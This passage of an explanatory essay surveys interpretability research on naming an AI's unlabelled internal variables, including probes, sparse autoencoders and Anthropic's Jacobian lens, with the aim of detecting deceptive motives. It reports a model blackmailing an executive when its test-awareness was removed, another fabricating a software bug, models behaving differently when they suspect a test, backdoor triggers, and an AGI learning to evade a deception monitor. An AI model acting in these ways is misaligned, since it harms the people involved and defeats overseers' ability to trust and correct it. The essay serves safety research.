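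People would also have to be able to recognise what a new word for something in an image refers to. If someone named whatever else distinguishes men's retinas from women's, a trainer could teach the name by pointing, as with the chick's bead, only if pupils could learn to see the difference. Researchers could already test this by giving the unknown property a made-up name, showing people photographs that the network scores high or low for it, and checking whether they can apply the name to new photographs.

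## Finding and naming such categories inside an artificial general intelligence

The researchers who studied the retina network knew what it had learned to predict. But an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, would learn and use a vast number of categories, and nobody would have a list of them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described what a brain-like AGI might look like inside. Such an AGI would learn by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Nobody has built one, and Byrnes guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later.

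### A world model without labels

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and learns from experience. The built-in part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate drives and reactions such as hunger and pain. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write most of the built-in part. What the learning part learns would include a world model, which is the AGI's knowledge of what things are like and what tends to happen next.

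The world model would be made of internal variables, which are quantities or patterns of activity that stand for things the AGI has learned. None would have a label. For example, an AGI selling furniture might have a variable that rises when a customer will buy if left alone for a minute but will leave if someone speaks to her. An engineer who inspected the world model would see a number going up and down, among millions of others, with nothing to connect it to customers.

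Byrnes warns against relying on being able to read such a model. Some variables may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of habits that a charismatic salesperson picks up. Even if engineers could understand any one variable with enough care, they would have millions to study. The AGI would also keep learning, so its variables would change after the engineers had studied them. And a company that kept pausing its AGI to check it would fall behind one that didn't. He compares the task to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a list of the connections in his brain.

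The first of these problems is about whether a description exists, and the other three are about time and labour, which better tools might reduce. All four are arguments rather than findings, and Byrnes's views on how to control such an AGI are tentative.

Byrnes also suggests a partial remedy. Programmers could attach small predictors to the world model and train each one, from labelled examples, to respond to a single topic. He imagines 30,000 of them, one for each word in the dictionary. Engineers could then see that the furniture AGI was thinking about sofas and money. They would probably miss its category for customers who want to be left alone, because the dictionary has no word for that category. He worries that such predictors give only a "small, foggy, and distorted window" into the world model.

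### From a number to a usable name

To use an unlabelled variable, engineers have to find it, describe when it is active, give it a name other people can use, and check that the description still holds in new situations.

In the furniture shop, finding the variable means picking out one pattern that affects what the AGI does. To describe it, the engineers could collect the moments when it was high and look for what they have in common. Perhaps the customers at those moments had all sat on the same sofa twice. The engineers might then call the variable "leave her alone". The name is usable if a shop assistant who has never seen the data can use it to predict which customers will score high.

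The engineers then have to test the AGI somewhere else, such as an online shop, where customers can't sit on anything. If the variable still rises for customers who buy when left alone, the name was good. If it was only tracking people who sat down twice, the name was wrong, even though it fitted all the data from the first shop. The engineers should also change the variable and see whether the AGI starts pestering the customer, because a variable can carry information that the AGI never uses.

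Researchers who studied human experts left different steps unfinished. Biederman and Shiffrar had a usable description of the cue chick sexers rely on but never checked it on new chicks. The mammogram researchers can measure radiologists' first impressions but can't yet describe what produces them.

### What the human cases support

Chick sexing gives reason to hope that such categories can be found and named. Biederman had long failed to find a cue for telling the sexes apart, until one expert's circles on some photographs led him to it. So a description may exist even if outsiders have failed to find it and experts haven't volunteered it. An AGI should be easier to study than a human expert, because engineers can record all its activity, rerun the same moment many times and change one variable at a time.

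The chick-sexing example supports a weaker claim than this. Biederman already knew that the two categories were male and female, he had photographs sorted into them, and Carlson could point to what distinguished them. Engineers with an unlabelled variable would have none of these advantages. The case is also famous partly because it turned out well. The neonatal nurses are better support, since interviewers learned many signs from them, including some that were in no textbook.

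Engineers could record and alter an AGI's activity, which would let them test a description of a category quickly, but someone would still have to think of the description first. Google's researchers had the same access to their retina network, and most of what it uses to distinguish men from women still has no name.

The argument for doubt starts from radiologists' first impressions of mammograms. If an AGI had many variables like the signal behind those impressions, engineers could find the variables but be unable to say what they were.

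But the mammogram researchers' difficulty is only weak evidence that engineers with full access to an AGI would fail to find and name such categories, because the researchers could not look inside a radiologist's brain or change what was there. Texture measurements also predict the radiologists' ratings fairly well, so part of the signal is measurable even if it is hard to describe. Still, the research shows that a signal can be useful and remain undescribed after a decade of work.

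Neither argument shows how many of an AGI's variables would be like the chick's bead and how many like the texture of a breast. We can't estimate this from a few well-known cases, because nobody chose them to represent human skills, let alone an AGI's.

#### From images to motives

Sexing chicks, reading mammograms and recognizing Greebles are all visual tasks. Engineers working on safety would care more about abstract variables, such as a plan to deceive someone, and it is unclear how much we can learn about these from the visual cases.

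Motives should be harder to check than a chick's sex, because there is no equivalent of the genetic test that can settle the sex. Byrnes points out that programmers can label an AGI's lies only when they catch them. A predictor trained on those labels might learn to recognise "I am about to get caught" instead of "I am lying".

Labels from other people's behaviour don't fully solve this. Byrnes suggests training predictors on videos in which, for example, Alice deceives Bob. A variable that rises when the AGI watches Alice lie may not rise when the AGI itself lies to its programmers. He calls this the first-person problem and doesn't know how to solve it.

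An AGI's motives may be easier to name than the categories these experts perceive, because people have always had reasons to talk about bluffing, bribery and revenge, while hardly anyone has needed a word for the texture of a breast that will later develop cancer. The perceptual cases may therefore exaggerate how hard it would be to name an AGI's motives. They may also understate how hard it would be to check the names.

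### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers already try to find variables inside language models, the networks behind chatbots. Their simplest tool is the probe. To find a variable for truth, for example, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish the model's activity on a thousand true statements from its activity on a thousand false ones.

As with AlphaZero, this requires knowing what to look for. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a similar problem, which he credits to Paul Christiano and others. To ask a model about a variable, you have to train it on examples of that variable. If the variable is a hidden cause that nobody has observed, there may be no examples.

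A probe can also fail because the researcher's categories differ slightly from the network's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Simple probes did badly at identifying which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Neel Nanda later found that simple probes worked well at identifying whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented the board in terms that suited its task, and these were easy to understand once someone had thought of them.

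Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity by adding up a few patterns from a very long list:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the second network for poor copies and for using many patterns at once, so most of the f's are zero. A researcher then reads the passages where one f is high and tries to say what they share. If they all mention bridges, she might call that pattern "bridges".

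A researcher's name for a pattern can fit every passage she reads and still be wrong about others. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a pattern that seemed to mean "starts with S" could be inactive on the word "short", because a separate pattern for "short" was active in its place. A researcher who read only the passages in which the first pattern was active would miss this exception.

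The patterns a sparse autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with the same data but different random starting points. In one comparison, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their patterns. It is therefore risky to treat each pattern as a category the model itself uses.

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed as safety tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes built from the patterns these autoencoders find were worse than ordinary probes at recognising kinds of harmful request not used in training. So the tool that could find unlabelled categories did worse when a description had to hold in new situations.

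### Asking the model

Current models do not always describe their own workings accurately, so engineers may not be able to rely on an AGI to tell them what its variables mean. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

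The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and had separately learned to add. The method it gave was correct but was not the one it had used, much as a person may give a plausible reason for a choice that had another cause.

Models have done better in other tests. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky bets, without any description of it. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. This resembles people learning from feedback alone and then correctly describing what they learned. Some of the models were trained to behave differently whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They could sometimes report having a trigger, but usually could not state what it was.

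Researchers can also test whether a model detects a concept added to its internal activity. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activity pattern for a concept, such as "bread", while a model was working on something else. Even with the most favourable settings, the best model detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials. This is still impressive, because the text given to the model contained no clue to the concept.

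### What a language model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more systematic way to find what a model can put into words. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts planning where to go shopping, which you can describe, with the brain's adjustments to your posture, which you don't notice. The researchers ask whether some of a model's internal activity is available for reporting and reasoning, as the shopping plan is. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

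A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to these numbers would affect the words the model might produce then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives a score for every item in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × J × h

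Here h is the list of numbers at some layer, J converts changes at that layer into their average effect on the last layer, and W converts the last layer into scores for words. The highest scores give a short list of words that the model is disposed to output at some point, though perhaps not immediately. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was not in the prompt or the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in this model.

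These swaps show that the model uses the words in the readout. Most studies of human experts lack such a check. Gurnee and colleagues built the method to find variables that affect speech, so finding that these variables are also used in reasoning is more informative than finding that they affect speech.

#### Knowledge used without being reported

The researchers then tested whether a model also uses knowledge outside this readout. They gave it passages in Spanish or another language and replaced the pattern for that language's name with the pattern for a different one, such as French. In a second set of experiments, they gave the model text broken into lines of a certain width and altered the patterns for the number of characters in a line.

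| Task | Did the language or number appear in the readout? | Did altering it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Say whether a sentence in another language has been inserted | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Say how many characters a line has | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
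| Continue the text, breaking lines at the same width | Almost never | No |

In one trial, the model correctly gave a line's length as 46 characters. After the researchers altered the numbers in the readout, it gave 65. But when the model was only continuing the text, the same alteration did not change where it broke the line. It must have had information about the line's length in some form, because it broke lines in about the right place.

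This looks much like a skilled person who can do something without being able to say how, except that the model could report the line's length when asked. The number then appeared in the readout and affected the answer. So the model can report a variable that was missing from the readout, much as a chick sexer can say more about a bead when asked about a particular chick.

The readout accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but this figure doesn't measure what share of the model's categories can be named. Gurnee and colleagues examined the activity patterns for ordinary concepts, all of which had names, and found that only 6 or 7% of the typical pattern lay in the part the readout captures. The model relied mostly on that small part when it reported a concept. When the researchers swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's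 five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

A harder problem is that every property in these experiments already had a name. The lens can produce only items from the model's vocabulary, and the basic version gives single words or pieces of words, so the lens can't show whether the model has useful categories that no word fits.

The readout might still hint at a category that has no name. After the model had read a list of eight animals, the readout was full of animal names, including some that hadn't appeared in the list yet, so the category "animal" showed up through its members. A category without a name might likewise show up as a set of words that seem to belong together for no obvious reason, and someone would then have to work out what they shared.

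#### One word with several meanings

Even a plain English word in the readout can be hard to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails suggesting that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. "Fake" appeared in the readout, apparently because the model recognised that the scenario was artificial. In another test, a different Claude model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared again, apparently because the model was about to fabricate something. An alarm set for "fake" would go off both when a model suspected a test and when it was cheating.

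The researchers could separate these meanings only by looking at the context and altering the activity. In the email test, they removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model's output called the situation a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it tried to blackmail the executive rose from none to 13 of 180. So the model had behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test. But removing the patterns for "fake" and "sham" may also have affected other processing related to deception, so it is hard to be sure that the researchers changed only this representation.

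The results are fairly encouraging for people worried about models' motives. Words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readout when a model was considering a bad action, while the variables furthest from the readout mostly concerned grammar and other routine details. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the readout, as line breaking does, if the model had practised it enough. This would be the worst case for an engineer, because practice would make the behaviour more reliable and harder to see.

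### What changes in a brain-like AGI

Language models are unusually well suited to this method because they learn mostly from text that people wrote, so many of their categories already have names, and because they produce words at every step. A brain-like AGI might also learn to talk, but talking would be one skill among many. It could learn a category years before it had any reason to mention it, much as a child can catch a ball before she can explain how.

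Another difference is that a brain-like AGI would keep changing its connections as it worked. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed during use, so Gurnee and colleagues could calculate their lens once for each model and keep using it. In a brain-like AGI, a lens or probe calculated in January might be wrong by June, and engineers might not notice. They would need to keep testing their names for its categories against new examples, as a hatchery keeps checking its sexers.

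Information in a language model passes through the layers once for each word, whereas activity in a brain loops back to regions it has already passed through. The theory that inspired the lens relies on such loops, so a brain-like AGI might fit the theory better than a language model. But nobody has shown that a lens based on the average effect on later words would work in a system that thinks for hours before it speaks.

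One advantage of a brain-like AGI is that its designers could build in predictors from the start, as Byrnes suggests. His 30,000 predictors resemble the lens, which also has one pattern for each item in a vocabulary. The lens gets its patterns from how the model uses words, while Byrnes's predictors would need people to label examples. In a system that talks, engineers could use both methods and examine the cases where the results differed.

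### Would an AGI share our concepts?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic that people could understand an AGI's categories. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. On this view, an AGI would have a concept of trees for much the same reason we do.

Wentworth argues that a natural concept summarises information that appears in many places at once. If you measure bright light outside your house, you can predict bright light outside your office. "Daytime" names what these measurements have in common. He expects an AGI to find some concepts that people lack, but thinks people could understand them, as someone who has always lived in a desert and has no word for snow could understand it once she saw some.

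AlphaZero is good evidence for this, since it arrived at many human chess concepts on its own, and grandmasters seemed to learn something from its new ones. But chess has a small board and fixed rules, so humans and AI may be more likely to arrive at the same concepts there than in the rest of the world.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as networks become more capable, those trained on images and those trained on text increasingly represent the same things as similar. By their measure, though, the match between the two kinds of network reached only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and they could not say whether the rest was noise or a real difference. Both kinds had also learned from pictures and words that people had chosen to record.

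The main evidence for alien concepts is that image classifiers use patterns people can't see. Different networks often learn the same patterns, which is why a picture altered to fool one network can fool another. But these patterns may result partly from training on labelled images, and a brain-like AGI would learn in other ways. They are therefore a reason to expect some of its categories to be alien, but not most.

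The mammogram signal complicates Wentworth's test because it appears in many patches of the same breast and in the opposite breast, yet nobody can name it. Such redundancy makes a category easier to detect, since you can pick it up from almost any part, but not easier to describe.

A network can recognise a familiar category by unfamiliar cues. The retina network distinguishes men from women, but most of the cues it uses are unfamiliar to us. An AGI might likewise have our concept of lying but recognise lies by signs that nobody could explain. That would be fine for many safety purposes, because engineers mainly need to know that the variable stands for lying.

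Byrnes has a more basic worry about the hypothesis. An AGI would have to think about things that don't exist yet, including its own inventions. Even if people and the AGI agreed about what "honest" means today, they might disagree about whether a copy of someone's mind can honestly sign her name. Engineers can't check a concept in situations that nobody has encountered.

### Alarms without names

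Engineers can sometimes use a variable without naming it. If it rises before an AGI does something dangerous, they can stop the AGI whenever it rises. This works best when the right response is the same whatever the variable means. The proposal to send mammograms that look abnormal at a glance to a second reader works the same way.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about one such alarm, which would go off when an AGI met a situation its concepts didn't fit. For example, the built-in predictors might disagree in new ways, or the world model might settle on an explanation to which it normally assigns a very low probability. Detecting this confusion would be much easier than working out what the AGI was confused about.

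He is less sure what should happen next. The AGI could drop any plan that set off the alarm, which is safe unless stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be when flying a plane. But if almost every useful plan set off the alarm, the AGI would do nothing, and its programmers would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive until the AGI was useful again.

False alarms are a problem even for a very good detector. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported probes that caught at least 95% of a language model's deceptive answers in their tests, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. On the usual assumption of equal bell curves, that is a d' of about 4, far better than any radiologist's first impression. Byrnes roughly guesses that an AGI running at human speed might have 10 thoughts a second, or 864,000 a day. If the probe checked each one, it would raise more than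 8,600 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to allow only one a day would cut the deceptive thoughts it caught from 95% to less than a quarter. Real thoughts come in related sequences, so engineers could do better by combining several readings, but they would still have to decide which alarms deserved attention, and that would be much easier if they knew what had set off each alarm.

An alarm may also stop working if engineers train the AGI to avoid it. An AGI that loses reward each time the alarm sounds could learn to behave well, or to keep misbehaving in a way the alarm misses. Gurnee and colleagues found a hopeful example of the first outcome. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new ethical words from its internal activity undid most of the improvement.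 The readout and the behaviour changed together in that experiment, but nobody knows whether they would in a more capable system that gained something by changing one without the other.

A name matters most when the AGI moves to a new setting. Suppose an unnamed variable has risen before every lie the AGI told in the laboratory. Since all the lies took place during tests, the variable might represent lying, or the AGI's belief that it is being tested. Engineers who suspected this could set up an honest task that looked like a test and a temptation to lie that looked like ordinary work, then see which one made the variable rise. But they would have to think of both interpretations first to know which situations to try.
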